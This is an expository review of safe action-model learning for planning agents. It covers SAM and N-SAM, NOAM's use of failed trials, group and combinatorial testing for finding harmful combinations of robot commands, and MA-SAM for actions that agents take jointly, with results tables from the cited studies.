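Numeric SAM, or N-SAM, permits the command anywhere in the convex hull of the successful trials, which is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains them all. Here the hull is the triangle with those three points as corners, and it includes the untried setting (20, 20). Permitting the whole hull is safe if the true preconditions are linear inequalities that must all hold, because a linear inequality that holds at two points also holds everywhere on the straight line between them. N-SAM does not permit (40, 40), which would also work, because it lies outside the triangle and the trials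 don't rule out a limit of 60.

An agent can't safely assume that actions between harmless trials are also harmless if the region of safe actions has a dent or a hole. For example, if a post stood in the middle of the bench, an arm might work safely on either side of it but hit it halfway between.

N-SAM learns numeric effects by linear regression, which finds the formula that fits the numbers before and after each trial. With n numeric variables, it needs at least n + 1 suitably different trials before it permits a command. Mordoch and colleagues removed this restriction in N-SAM*, a later version that can permit a command after one success, but only at the setting where it worked. They prove that no safe learner could permit more from the same trials.

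Stern and Juba's kind of bound does not carry over to such limits. Suppose the robot's tasks always put L and R on a quarter circle of radius 60. The command works everywhere on this arc, because L + R never exceeds 85. But the hull of any number of points on the arc is a polygon that touches the arc only at those points, so the next task will almost certainly fall outside the polygon, however many trials the robot has seen. Mordoch and colleagues point out that earlier learning theory implies that no safe learner can be guaranteed to solve most tasks when a limit links two variables, even one as simple as x ≤ y. Such a guarantee is possible when each variable has its own limits.

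In practice, the caution rules out many usable actions. In a warehouse domain called Depots, N-SAM and N-SAM* permitted actions in at most 36% of the test cases where those actions would have worked. PlanMiner, a learner with no safety guarantee, permitted them in all of those cases after learning from two recorded plans. But in another domain, Farmland, 43% of the actions that PlanMiner permitted would have failed.

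### What a failed trial can teach

So far the robot has learned only from successes. Suppose it now tries to extend the right arm at (50, 50), and the force limit stops it. This failure does not help establish which settings are safe, as Mordoch, Benyamin and colleagues (2026) prove in *Online Learning of Numeric Action Models for Planning*. When the preconditions are conjunctions of linear inequalities, meaning that all the inequalities must hold, the largest region that a learner can safely permit is the convex hull of the successes, however many failures it has also seen.

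The proof depends on the hull itself being a region bounded by linear inequalities. It contains all the successes, and it can't contain a failure because the command works everywhere inside it. So the hull fits all the evidence and might be exactly the region where the command works. An action model that permitted anything beyond it could be wrong. In the example, the failure at (50, 50) shows that if the limit is on L + R, it is below 100. It could still be 60, so the robot has no grounds for trying 70.

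This depends on the learner knowing nothing more about the limit. A failure can enlarge the region known to be safe if it rules out one of a few possible limits. Suppose the builders know that the limit is either L + R ≤ 90 or 2L + R ≤ 120, and both fit everything the robot has seen so far. A failure at (0, 95) would rule out the second, which allows that setting, and the robot could then safely use every setting that the first allows.

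Failures are more useful for finding out what can't work. In *Action Model Learning with Guarantees*, Aineto and Scala (2024) keep track of every action model that fits the evidence, a set known as a version space. They do this for facts that are either true or false, and store only the most cautious and most permissive models. The cautious one, called the sound model, is the same as SAM's safe model and permits a command only if it works in every model in the set. The permissive one, called the complete model, permits a command if it works in at least one. If a planner finds no plan even with the complete model, none exists.

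A failure makes the complete model stricter but doesn't change the sound model, which becomes more permissive after successes. After the three trials in the table, the robot might try to extend its right arm with the left arm out and the wrist turned. If this fails, at least one of "left arm retracted" and "wrist level" must be a true precondition, so the complete model will then forbid the command when both facts are false. If the command later works with the wrist turned and the left arm retracted, the learner deletes "wrist level", and the earlier failure now proves that the left arm has to be retracted. The learner can't use a failure to learn a command's effects, because the command never took effect.

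When the two ends meet, only one candidate is left, and the learner knows that it has found the true model. The bandit rules gave it no way to know this. But the ends can meet only if the robot has failed at least once with every command that has any preconditions. A robot can avoid collisions without ever having had one, but it can't be certain that the left arm's position matters until an extension has failed. If no candidate is left, an assumption was wrong. For instance, a sensor may have misread the state, or the true preconditions may not be a plain list.

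Aineto and Scala tested both models in four planning domains, using half of the recorded successes and failures for learning and half for testing. The score combined the share of actions permitted by the model that worked with the share of workable actions that the model permitted. The complete model generally scored higher at first, but the sound model overtook it as evidence accumulated. The sound model did especially well in a block-stacking domain with 882 failures and 66 successes, where the preconditions are strict and a cautious model is nearly correct.

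### NOAM

The Numeric Online Action Model Learner (NOAM), which Mordoch, Benyamin and colleagues presented along with the theorem, uses both kinds of model while the agent is acting. For each task in a series, NOAM first looks for a plan using a safe action model, which it learns from successes with N-SAM*. If it finds a plan, the agent carries it out. Otherwise NOAM looks for a plan using an optimistic action model, and the agent attempts it, though some of its commands may fail. If there is no optimistic plan either, or if the plan fails, the agent explores and then updates both models.

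NOAM has to work out why a command failed before it can learn from the failure, and it uses the safe model to do this. If the state satisfied every fact on the safe model's list, it satisfied every fact the command actually requires, so a number must have been out of range. If the numbers were inside the hull, a fact must have been missing. If neither condition holds, NOAM sets the failure aside until it has a better safe model.

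When a command failed because a fact was missing, NOAM records that at least one of the facts that were false is a true precondition, much as Aineto and Scala do. When a number was out of range, NOAM draws a straight boundary between the successes and the nearest failure, as far as possible from both. For the robot, the boundary would lie halfway between the triangle and (50, 50), at L + R = 80. This is a guess, and it would allow some commands that fail if the true limit were 70. The true limit is 90, so the guess is too strict here. NOAM's "optimistic" model can therefore forbid commands that would work, unlike Aineto and Scala's complete model.

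Known failures also help the agent avoid new ones. During exploration, NOAM prioritizes commands whose outcome it can't predict. It skips a command if the safe model already permits it or if the known facts rule it out. It also skips a numeric setting if adding it to the successes would make the hull include a known failure. For example, the command failed at (50, 50), which lies on the straight line from (0, 0) to (70, 70). If it worked at (70, 70), it would have to work at (50, 50) too, so the robot can skip (70, 70).

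Mordoch and colleagues evaluated NOAM in nine domains with 100 problems each. They used 80 problems for learning and 20 for testing, and rotated the split five times.

| Domain | Workable actions that the safe model permits | Problems solved, safe model | Problems solved, optimistic model | Optimistic plans in which a command fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counters | 79% | 97% | 97% | 3% |
| Depots | 24% | 71% | 94% | 1% |
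| Driverlog | 52% | 53% | 100% | 0% |
| Farmland | 41% | 95% | 91% | 5% |
| Pogo | 36% | 81% | 24% | 76% |
| Rovers | 68% | 50% | 88% | 0% |
| Sailing | 73% | 71% | 63% | 17% |
| Satellite | 7% | 24% | 71% | 2% |
| Sword | 22% | 96% | 93% | 7% |

The last column gives these plans as a share of all test problems. The safe model never produced one. In Farmland, with either model, the plans for a further 4% of the problems missed a numeric goal because of small numerical errors. On average the safe model solved 71% of the problems and the optimistic one 80%, but neither was better in every domain. In Sword, the safe model permitted only 22% of the workable actions and still solved nearly every problem, presumably because it had seen the actions that a typical task needs. The planner ran out of time on about two thirds of the problems that the safe model left unsolved, because the model's long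 lists of preconditions slow down planning as well as restricting which actions are allowed.

Sword also shows how a cautious precondition can protect against an incorrectly learned effect. One action adds four sticks to the agent's stock. In training, the agent always took this action when it had no sticks, so both models learned that the action sets the number of sticks to four. The safe model also required the agent to have no sticks beforehand, and in that case adding four and setting the number to four give the same result. The optimistic model lacked this condition, so it predicted the wrong number whenever the agent already had sticks.

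How NOAM chose what to explore mattered a great deal in some domains. In Pogo, it solved 24% of the training problems when it explored at random and 75% when it preferred unpredictable commands. But in Rovers, random exploration did better, solving 67% against 56%. A version that always used the optimistic model, even when a safe plan was available, did better than the full system in both Rovers and Satellite. Mordoch and colleagues explain that the agent learns nothing from carrying out a safe plan, because the plan contains only commands whose outcome the agent already knows.

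They also compared NOAM with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, in the two domains where the number of objects was fixed. PPO solved 61% of the test problems in Sword and 1% in Pogo, while NOAM's safe model solved 96% and 81%. The test conditions suited NOAM better, because it assumes there are no random outcomes or hidden facts, while PPO is designed to cope with them.

### If failures caused damage

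Mordoch and colleagues assume "for simplicity" that a failed action leaves the state unchanged, and NOAM's results depend on this assumption. In each of the 80 training problems, the agent can explore until it has made 100 successful steps or 50,000 failed attempts. The published results include how accurate the models are and how many problems they solve, but not how many failures it took to learn them. If the two-armed robot had no force limit, some of those failures would be collisions, which would destroy the robot long before it learned a good action model.

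SAM learning would first need a different definition of success, because it counts a command as successful if it takes effect. If an arm reached full extension but cracked a gearbox on the way, the learner would count the trial as a success and delete "left arm retracted" from the preconditions. It would have to count a trial as successful only if the damage signal was 0. That would still not be enough if damage builds up or occurs by chance. If a gearbox cracks after ten light knocks, the first nine would count as successes. If lifting a box with both grippers strains a wrist one time in twenty, the learner would have a 95% chance of approving the lift after the first attempt. The proof of safety depends on one trial without damage being enough to show that the command is harmless in that state, but with random damage it would take many.

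A designer could also keep two lists of conditions for each command, one for when it works and one for when it is harmless. Many commands can fail harmlessly, such as closing a gripper that is already closed, and these failures would count as successes for the second list. NOAM could then carry out optimistic plans and explore as before, provided that each command satisfied the second list when it was executed, and its failures would only waste time.

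However, the robot could not use this method to expand the set of actions it is allowed to take. The second list would forbid every command until a record showed that command doing no damage. After that, the robot would try the command only in states that satisfied the list, and such trials can't remove any of the list's conditions. The same is true of numbers, since a trial inside the hull never enlarges it. The robot could learn which of the harmless commands work. But to learn that extending its arm with the wrist turned is also harmless, it would need a new demonstration or more knowledge of how the arm behaves, or it would have to risk damaging the arm.

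## Why do combinations need so many more trials?

Suppose the two-armed robot takes that risk, tries each of its twenty commands alone, and suffers no damage. These trials give it no information about extending both arms at once, because the collision needs both commands and no trial included both. The robot still has 190 pairs of commands to try. Even if order doesn't matter, there are 1,140 sets of three, 4,845 sets of four, and 1,048,555 sets of two or more in total. At one trial a minute, the pairs would take about three hours and the full list about two years. A robot with forty commands would need about two million years for its full list. Some sets are impossible, such as opening and closing the same gripper at once, but the number of possible sets still grows in much the same way.

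If each set of commands could be harmful or harmless regardless of the others, the robot could learn nothing about one set by trying another. It would have to try them all, causing every kind of damage its commands can cause. To learn about a set without trying it, the robot needs an assumption that connects that set to the ones it has tried.

### Assumptions about harmful combinations

A common assumption is that harm involves only a few actions at once. If no harmful combination needs more than two commands, the robot can stop after testing the 190 pairs. Collisions often fit this assumption because only two moving parts need to collide, but an overloaded power supply does not. If a fuse blows whenever any seven of twenty motors run together, tests of six or fewer motors will never blow it, even though all 77,520 sets of seven will.

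Many methods also assume that any set containing a harmful combination is itself harmful, a property called monotonicity. Under this assumption, if one test of ten commands together causes no harm, then all 45 pairs among them are safe, as is every larger set drawn from the ten. The assumption fails when another action cancels the harm. If the robot raises its left arm while extending both, one arm may pass over the other, and we would wrongly conclude from the test that extending both arms is safe on its own.

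Monotonicity also makes some harmful sets impossible to detect. *Non-Adaptive Learning a Hidden Hipergraph* (2015) gives the example of an item that is harmful alone and also forms a harmful pair with a second item. Every test that includes the pair includes the first item, so the test is harmful whether or not the pair adds any harm. A robot that only needs to know what to avoid doesn't need to detect the pair, since it will avoid the first item anyway.

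A further assumption is that harmful combinations are rare enough for a large test to have a reasonable chance of causing no harm. Suppose instead that ten commands move the left arm, ten move the right, and every left-right pair causes a collision. Then 100 of the 190 pairs are harmful. A test of five commands chosen at random would avoid a collision only about 3% of the time, so large tests would nearly always cause damage without showing that any pair is safe.

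### Covering arrays

Software testers rely mainly on the assumption that few factors interact. A factor is anything that can take several values, such as a program setting. A covering array of strength t is a list of tests that includes every combination of values for any t factors at least once. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the example of a word processor with ten text effects that are each on or off. There are 1,024 ways to set them, but 13 tests include all eight on-off patterns of every three effects, because each test covers one pattern for each of the 120 possible sets of three.

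Eight tests cover every pair of the robot's twenty commands, with both on, either one on alone, and both off. The robot runs each command in four of the first seven tests, using a different set of four tests for each command. There are 35 such sets, enough for all twenty commands. Any two sets of four tests out of seven overlap, so every two commands run together at least once. The sets also differ, so each command runs at least once without the other. In the eighth test the robot runs nothing, which covers the case where both commands are off.

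For n commands with v possible values each, the number of tests needed to cover every combination of values for any t commands grows roughly in proportion to vᵗ log n. Extra commands therefore add few tests, but raising t by one multiplies the number of tests by about v. Sarkar, Colbourn and colleagues (2016), in *Partial Covering Arrays*, describe a closely related upper bound as not far from the best possible. They also show that testers can save many tests by leaving a small share of combinations uncovered, but a robot that did this would not know whether the omitted combinations were safe.

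In 1999, NIST began investigating how many factors real failures involve. For six kinds of software, Kuhn and colleagues list the share of failures that involved no more than a given number of factors.

| Software | One factor | At most two | At most three | At most four | At most five | At most six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66% | 97% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Web browser | 29% | 76% | 95% | 97% | 99% | 100% |
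| Web server | 42% | 70% | 89% | 96% | 96% | 100% |
| NASA database | 68% | 93% | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Network security | 17% | 62% | 87% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | not reported | 53% | 74% | 89% | 100% | 100% |

Testing only pairs could therefore have missed between 3% and 47% of these failures. Researchers had planted the faults in the aircraft software. NIST reports that it has never seen a failure that involved more than six factors, and several studies found that arrays of strength four to six detected everything that exhaustive testing did. Even so, NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* states that there is no guarantee of finding every defect.

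These figures include only failures that somebody noticed and traced. A fault that needs nine particular values at once would rarely cause a failure, so it is unlikely to appear in these records. Kuhn and colleagues suggest that testing and use remove the simple faults first, so the ones that remain involve more factors. The network security products fit this explanation, since they were already in use and only 17% of their failures involved a single factor. The medical devices were also in use, but 66% of their failures involved a single factor, which doesn't fit. None of the six systems is a robot. A robot's motors share a power supply and a workspace, so the limit of six factors may not hold for physical damage.

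Covering arrays can handle an action that prevents harm, because they treat "off" as a value. If the robot's arms collide when both extend and the left one is not raised, the damage depends on three factors. An array of strength three includes that combination, but an array of strength two may not.

A covering array can reveal that some combination is harmful without identifying which one. In each of the robot's first seven tests, about eleven commands run at a time, so any of around 60 pairs could have caused a collision. *Faster Location in Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2023) uses locating arrays, which also require that no two combinations appear in exactly the same tests. If only one combination is harmful, a tester can then identify it from which tests failed.

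### Group testing and hidden graphs

Group testing began during the Second World War, when the US public health service pooled blood samples from several people and tested them for syphilis together, testing individuals only if the pool was positive. When k of n people are infected and k is small, the number of tests usually grows in proportion to k log n, according to the survey *Group Testing* (2019).

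In ordinary group testing, one infected sample makes a pool positive. The robot's problem is complex group testing, as Pham and Ta (2026) call it in *A Fast Hierarchical Splitting Approach for Non-Adaptive Learning of Random Hypergraphs*, where a test is positive only if it includes every member of some harmful combination. If the combinations are pairs, researchers describe them as a hidden graph, in which each command is a dot and a line joins two dots if those commands are harmful together. The tester chooses a set of dots and learns only whether a line joins any two of them. *On Learning Graphs with Edge-Detecting Queries* (Abasi and Bshouty, 2018) gives the example of a chemist who mixes several chemicals in a test tube, sees whether anything reacts, and wants to know which pairs are responsible.

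If the robot knows that exactly one pair is harmful, it can find the pair quickly. In *Finding a Hidden Edge*, Kupfer and Nisan (2022) consider tests that include each command with probability one half. A harmful test must contain both members of the pair, so it clears every command it left out. Each test has a one-in-eight chance of clearing any given innocent command. For n commands, 24 ln n tests can be enough to clear all the innocent ones, which is about 72 tests for the robot's twenty commands. They also give a more careful design with 4 log₂ n tests, rounded up, which is 18 for the robot.

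*Learning a Hidden Graph Using O(log N) Queries per Edge* (Angluin and Chen, 2004) shows that when there may be m harmful pairs among n actions, a number of tests proportional to m log n is enough if the tester can choose each test after seeing the earlier results. Abasi and Bshouty prove that if the tester must fix all the tests in advance, the number must grow at least as fast as m² log n, even if the tester chooses the tests at random and accepts a moderate chance of error.

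Fixing the tests in advance takes many tests when one command belongs to many harmful pairs. Suppose extending the left arm causes a collision with any of nine right-arm commands. To find out whether a tenth does too, the robot needs a test that includes the left extension and the tenth command but none of the other nine. A robot that has already found the nine can leave them out, but one that plans every test in advance can't tell which to omit. For small robots, the formula can also give more tests than there are pairs. With twenty commands and ten harmful pairs, m² log₂ n is about 430, so testing the 190 pairs one by one would take fewer tests.

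Some researchers avoid needing so many tests by assuming that harmful combinations occur at random. *Non-adaptive Learning of Random Hypergraphs with Queries* (Austhof, Reyzin and Tani, 2025) extends earlier results of this kind from pairs to larger combinations. For triples, Pham and Ta need a number of tests proportional to m log n, where m is now the expected number of harmful triples, and in some cases they also reduce the computing time needed to interpret the results. They assume that every triple has the same small chance of being harmful, independently of the others. This assumption fits robots poorly, because an arm that gets in the way of one movement is likely to get in the way of several.

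### Larger harmful sets

The number of tests can grow much faster when harmful combinations are large and vary in size. Suppose the robot's twenty commands form ten harmful pairs with no command in common, and there may also be one harmful set of ten that takes one command from each pair. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of this kind. A test that includes both commands from any pair is harmful anyway, so it gives no information about the set of ten. Any other test can include at most one of the 1,024 sets, so the robot may have to test them all.

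Angluin and Chen show that, in general, the number of tests needed to find m harmful combinations of up to r commands must grow at least in proportion to (2m/r)^(r/2). Leaving out constant factors, the bound for 100 harmful combinations is 100 tests if r is 2, 2,500 if r is 4 and about 37,000 if r is 6. If all the combinations are the same size, small ones cannot hide large ones in this way. For that case, *Learning a Hidden Hypergraph* (Angluin and Chen, 2006) gives a method whose number of tests grows only in proportion to m, though still exponentially with r.

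Balkanski, Hanguir and Wang (2022), in *Learning Low Degree Hypergraphs*, avoid the exponential growth by assuming limited overlap between harmful combinations. If each command belongs to at most one harmful combination, the number of tests needed is nearly proportional to the number of commands, however large the combinations are. Part of their method finds a single harmful combination by repeatedly splitting the set of commands in half. If one half is harmful alone, the search continues there. If neither is, each half must contain part of the combination, so the tester searches each half with the other switched on.

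Finding one harmful pair among twenty commands this way takes at most 23 tests if the list is padded with dummy commands to 32, so that it always halves evenly. Between six and ten of those tests would cause harm. A robot may also be unable to run so many commands at once. If it can execute only two at a time, each test covers a single pair and it needs 190 tests.

### How many tests may be harmful?

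The methods above are meant to reduce the number of tests, and they count a harmful test the same as any other. This is reasonable when testing blood samples or a program that can be restarted, but much less so when testing a robot that might crack a gearbox.

*Constraining the Number of Positive Responses* (De Bonis, 2016) considers both the number of tests and the number of positive results, for tests in which positives damage the equipment or endanger the people running them. For example, a technician checking sealed radioactive sources for leaks may be exposed to radiation when handling a contaminated sample. Suppose at most one of 1,000 sources leaks. Testing each source separately takes up to 1,000 tests but gives at most one positive. Testing 32 groups of about 32, and then each source in the positive group, takes at most 64 tests and gives at most two positives. Testing ten groups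 of 100, then ten groups of ten from the positive group, and then each of the last ten sources takes at most 30 tests and gives at most three positives.

De Bonis uses a counting argument to find the limits of this trade-off. Each test is either harmful or clean. If two hypotheses about which items are harmful would produce the same results throughout, the tester cannot tell them apart, so each hypothesis needs its own sequence of results. With t tests and at most b harmful outcomes, the number of possible sequences is at most

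C(t,0) + C(t,1) + … + C(t,b),

where C(t,i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the t tests are harmful. The tester can therefore distinguish at most this many hypotheses, even when each test depends on earlier results. The argument assumes that a harmful combination always causes damage. If it does so only sometimes, the tester must also repeat tests that came out clean.

De Bonis analyses single harmful items, so the following figures for the robot's pairs were calculated for this report using the same argument. Suppose at most one of the robot's 190 pairs is harmful. That gives 191 hypotheses, one for each pair and one for the possibility that none is harmful.

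| Harmful outcomes allowed | Tests needed, at least | Hypotheses that this many tests can distinguish, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | impossible | 1 |
| 1 | 190 | 191 |
| 2 | 19 | 191 |
| 3 | 11 | 232 |
| 4 | 9 | 256 |
| 5 or more | 8 | 219 or more |

If the robot must be certain to avoid all harm, it can run only tests that would be harmless under every hypothesis, so it learns nothing about which one is true. If one harmful outcome is allowed, it can test the pairs one by one and stop at the first collision, which takes at most 190 tests. Allowing a second harmful outcome lowers the minimum number of tests needed in the worst case from 190 to 19, by far the largest reduction in the table.

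The counting argument does not show that 19 tests are enough, because the robot can only test sets of commands and cannot freely choose which pairs to test together. A simple strategy needs at most 37 tests and causes at most two harmful outcomes. The robot starts with one command and adds the others one at a time, running the whole set after each addition. If all 19 tests are clean, there is no harmful pair. If a test is harmful, the command just added must belong to the pair, because the set was clean without it. The robot then tests that command with each earlier one in turn until it finds the partner. In the worst case, the twentieth command causes the first collision and has 19 possible partners. The robot needs to test at most 18 of them, because if those are all harmless, the remaining one must be the partner. The total is then 19 + 18 = 37 tests.

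If every pair is equally likely to be the harmful one, the robot needs about 20 tests on average. It can reduce the worst case to 31 by starting with a test that runs the first eight commands together. If that test causes harm, the robot tests each of the 28 pairs among those eight separately. Otherwise it adds the remaining commands one by one as before.

The better strategy depends on how much harm a collision does. Testing pairs one by one takes up to 153 more tests than the 37-test strategy but causes at most one collision instead of two. In the worst case, it's therefore the better choice if avoiding a second collision is worth more than 153 extra tests. That might be true if a collision cracks a gearbox, but probably not if it only requires a few minutes of recalibration.

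If there may be two harmful pairs, there are 18,146 hypotheses, and a robot still limited to two harmful outcomes again needs at least 190 tests. Unless it knows in advance how many harmful pairs there are, it also needs at least as many harmful outcomes as harmful pairs, because establishing that a particular pair is harmful requires a harmful test that contains that pair and no other harmful one.

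The 37-test strategy also depends on monotonicity. Suppose the robot adds "raise the left arm" before it has added both extensions. Every later test then raises the left arm clear of the right one, and none of the 19 tests causes harm. The robot would conclude that every pair was safe, and its arms would collide the first time it extended both without raising the left.

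## How can an agent tell which action in a combination was responsible?

Group tests show whether a set of commands causes harm, but planning also requires knowing what each command contributes. Suppose the two-armed robot closes its left gripper and turns its right wrist at the same time, and a warning light comes on. The light may be triggered by only the gripper command, by only the wrist command, or by either one alone. It might also come on only when both motors draw power at once. A single joint trial can't distinguish these four explanations.

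If the robot reads its sensors once a second, it can't separate the effects of two commands that it executed within the same second, even if they weren't exactly simultaneous. *Safe Learning of Multi-Agent Action Models from Concurrent Joint Action Observations* (Mordoch, Karat and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an online shop whose monitoring system checks the database at fixed intervals. If one customer buys an item while another browses it, the system can't tell whether buying also marks the item as browsed.

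### How planning languages describe joint actions

The simplest way to describe joint actions is to give each one its own preconditions and effects, as if it were a single action. In 2001, Boutilier and Brafman objected in *Partial-Order Planning with Concurrent Interacting Actions* that the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents, and that most of these separate descriptions are unnecessary because many individual actions don't affect each other.

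Boutilier and Brafman add a third list to each command, beside its preconditions and effects. This concurrent action list contains the other commands that must, or must not, run at the same time for the command to have its stated effect. For example, an agent can pick up a block only if no other agent is picking up the same block. They treat a robot with several arms as a group of agents, one for each arm. The list for "extend the right arm" would then include "extend the left arm" as a command that must not run at the same time.

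Such a condition can also apply to just one of a command's effects. In their main example, two agents move blocks to another room by piling them on a table and carrying it. The blocks stay on the table if both agents lift together but slide off if only one lifts. Once they reach the other room, one agent can lower its side alone to tip all the blocks onto the floor. The description of "lift" therefore includes the conditional effect that the blocks fall when nobody is lifting the other side.

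A planner can use a joint action if its member actions have consistent preconditions and consistent effects, and every concurrent action list is satisfied. The joint action then has all of its members' effects. If one action makes a fact true and another makes it false, whoever writes the action descriptions has to notice the conflict and either forbid the pair or state what happens when both are taken together.

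Other planning languages derive some of these restrictions automatically. In PDDL 2.1, a version of the standard planning language, two commands can't run together if one changes a fact that the other changes or needs as a precondition (Furelos-Blanco and Jonsson, 2019, *Solving Multiagent Planning Problems with Concurrent Conditional Effects*). If the model lists "left arm retracted" as a precondition of extending the right arm, this rule forbids extending both at once, because extending the left arm makes that fact false. But if each arm swings across the middle of the bench and returns to where it started, neither swing changes any fact that the other needs. The rule therefore allows both swings at once, and the arms hit each other halfway.

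### MA-SAM

Mordoch and colleagues, some of whom also worked on NOAM, developed a way to learn these descriptions from records of several agents acting at once. Their algorithm, Multi-Agent Safe Action Model learning (MA-SAM), extends SAM learning, in which every fact starts out as a possible precondition and successful trials rule some of them out. It applies three rules to each recorded joint action:

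- If a fact was false beforehand, it is not a precondition of any command that ran.
- If a fact was false afterwards, it is not an effect of any command that ran.
- If a fact was false beforehand and true afterwards, it is an effect of at least one of the commands that ran.

The rules treat a command as a possible cause of a fact only if it names every object the fact is about. A command that names only the right arm can't have closed the left gripper. The warning light belongs to neither arm, so both commands remain possible causes.

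The third rule produces what is called a clause in logic, a list of alternatives of which at least one is true. For the joint trial above, the clause is "the gripper command switches on the light, or the wrist command does". The second rule can remove alternatives from it. Suppose the robot resets the light and closes the gripper alone, and the light stays off. The gripper command therefore doesn't switch on the light, so the robot learns that the wrist command does, without ever turning the wrist alone. This follows the paper's two-trial example, in which the second trial tests one action alone and identifies the cause.

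MA-SAM lets the planner use a command only if every fact is a known effect of the command, is known not to be one, or is on the command's list of preconditions. In the last case, as in SAM learning, an unnoticed effect changes nothing because the fact is already true. After the joint trial alone, the warning light meets none of these conditions for either the gripper or the wrist command, so MA-SAM leaves both commands out of the model.

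If the two commands always run together, no number of records will help. Even if the robot had seen the pair work a thousand times, MA-SAM would not permit either command, in that pair or otherwise.

MA-SAM+ fixes this by treating an unresolved set of commands as a single command, which Mordoch and colleagues call a macro-action. The macro-action "close the left gripper and turn the right wrist" has the preconditions of both commands, and the light coming on is one of its effects. The planner can use the pair without knowing which command turns on the light. MA-SAM+ creates a macro-action for each unresolved set and for every union of these sets, so in the worst case its running time grows exponentially with the number of agents.

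Sometimes an action in the macro-action is also a possible cause in another unresolved clause, whose other possible causes are all outside the macro-action. MA-SAM+ then can't determine whether the macro-action also has the effect in that clause, so it adds a precondition that the fact must already be true before the macro-action runs.

### How many records it takes

Ambiguity can make safe learning slow for any algorithm. Suppose each arm has ten commands, every command switches on the warning light, and the robot always issues one command to each arm. After seeing 99 of the 100 possible pairs, the robot still can't be sure what the last pair will do, because each pair it has seen includes at least one command that isn't in the last pair, and those commands might be the only ones that switch on the light. A safe learner therefore has to see all 100 pairs.

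Mordoch and colleagues turn this kind of example into a lower bound. Suppose there are n agents with A commands each, F facts, and at most k agents acting at once. In the worst case, the number of recorded plans that a safe learner needs grows at least in proportion to

(1/ε)(F · Aᵏ · C(n,k) + log(1/δ)),

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose which k agents act. As before, ε is the share of new tasks that the model may leave unsolved, and 1 − δ is the required confidence. When every agent acts at once and has ten commands, the factor Aᵏ · C(n,k) is 100 for two agents, 10,000 for four and 100 million for eight. For a single agent, the bound matches what SAM learning achieves apart from a constant factor, so no other safe learner could need far fewer records than SAM in the worst case.

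### The experiments

Mordoch and colleagues tested MA-SAM and MA-SAM+ in seven domains from a competition for multi-agent planners and an eighth based on *Overcooked*, a video game in which cooks prepare meals together. They compared both algorithms with ordinary SAM learning, which ignored every step in which more than one agent acted.

The researchers grouped compatible actions in their planners' plans into joint actions, but the plans still had few simultaneous actions. The researchers therefore inserted dummy actions at random, which only switch a meaningless fact on or off, and made this fact part of the goal in some problems. The table gives results for the largest number of observed steps reported in each domain.

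| Domain | Observed steps | Steps with one action, before dummies | Steps with one action, after dummies | Workable actions permitted, SAM | Workable actions permitted, MA-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 70 | 90% | 10% | 38% | 86% |
| Depots | 30 | 92% | 13% | 37% | 87% |
| Driverlog | 80 | 95% | 10% | 45% | 93% |
| Logistics | 100 | 76% | 12% | 55% | 99% |
| Overcooked | 800 | 85% | 32% | 65% | 91% |
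| Rovers | 1,000 | 88% | 15% | 59% | 86% |
| Satellite | 70 | 98% | 34% | 32% | 85% |
| Sokoban | 95 | 77% | 29% | 25% | 75% |

MA-SAM permits more than SAM in every domain, as expected, since SAM has to discard most of the records. In Blocks, Satellite and Sokoban, a planner using SAM's model solved none of the test problems. Macro-actions made the biggest difference when there was little data. After ten observed steps in Depots, 0% of the test problems were solved with MA-SAM and 73% with MA-SAM+.

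These results are weaker evidence about real teamwork than the percentages suggest. Not counting the dummies, joint actions had at most two members, and the average was at most 1.24, so the dummies created most of the ambiguity that the algorithms had to resolve. In a separate experiment in the Rovers domain, without dummies, MA-SAM and MA-SAM+ did not differ notably. With 16 rovers, no learner solved any test problems.

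More data sometimes lowered coverage. With MA-SAM, it fell to 0% in Blocks after 50 observed steps and in Logistics after 55. In Blocks, agents had been able to stack one block on another, with the dummy fact as an unnecessary precondition. Then an agent stacked a block in the same step that a dummy action switched that fact on. The first rule removed the fact from the preconditions of stacking, and the third made stacking a possible cause of the change. MA-SAM could no longer determine what stacking did, so it withdrew the action.

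MA-SAM could have avoided this loss by keeping the fact as a precondition until it resolved the ambiguity, as MA-SAM+ does for macro-actions. The old description was still safe, because stacking can't make a fact true if it is already true, and the planner could have kept using the action. MA-SAM+ also lost coverage in Satellite, with a 45% drop between 20 and 30 observed steps. Mordoch and colleagues point out that extra macro-actions also slow the planner, which had 15 minutes for each problem.

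### When commands interfere

MA-SAM and MA-SAM+ both assume that commands do not interfere with each other, so a joint action always has the combined effects of its members. They also learn only from plans that worked, which contain no collisions, so neither can discover that the robot's arms collide. If the robot has only extended one arm at a time, the model predicts that extending both will leave both extended.

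A planner that follows the PDDL 2.1 rule might still avoid the collision by luck, if "left arm retracted" is listed as a precondition for extending the right arm. But MA-SAM considers only facts about objects named in a command, so it can't list this precondition unless the designer has also named the left arm in the "extend the right arm" command.

Adding records of collisions wouldn't be enough to fix this. Suppose the robot extends each arm alone without damage, then extends both and they collide. The second rule implies that neither command causes damage, but the third implies that at least one does. No action model of the kind MA-SAM learns can fit all three trials, and the algorithm has no step for handling the contradiction because it assumes such contradictions can't occur. A designer could add one, since the contradiction proves that the two commands interact if the records are reliable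 and outcomes aren't random.

With fewer trials, there may be no contradiction. If the left arm is the only one the robot has extended by itself before the collision, MA-SAM attributes the collision to the right arm, which makes the robot too cautious. Agents can also end up not cautious enough. Suppose the records of the two agents with the table include only joint lifts, after which the blocks were still on the table. The second rule then implies that lifting one side doesn't make blocks fall. If the rest of the model allows it, a planner may have one agent lift its side alone, and the blocks will slide off.

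The experiments could not have exposed this problem. The planner that solved the test problems produced one command at a time, and Mordoch and colleagues checked macro-actions by executing their actions one after another. A robot could also run only one command at a time to avoid harm that occurs only when commands run together. This would stop the swinging arms from meeting, but the robot would work more slowly and couldn't lift a table with both arms.

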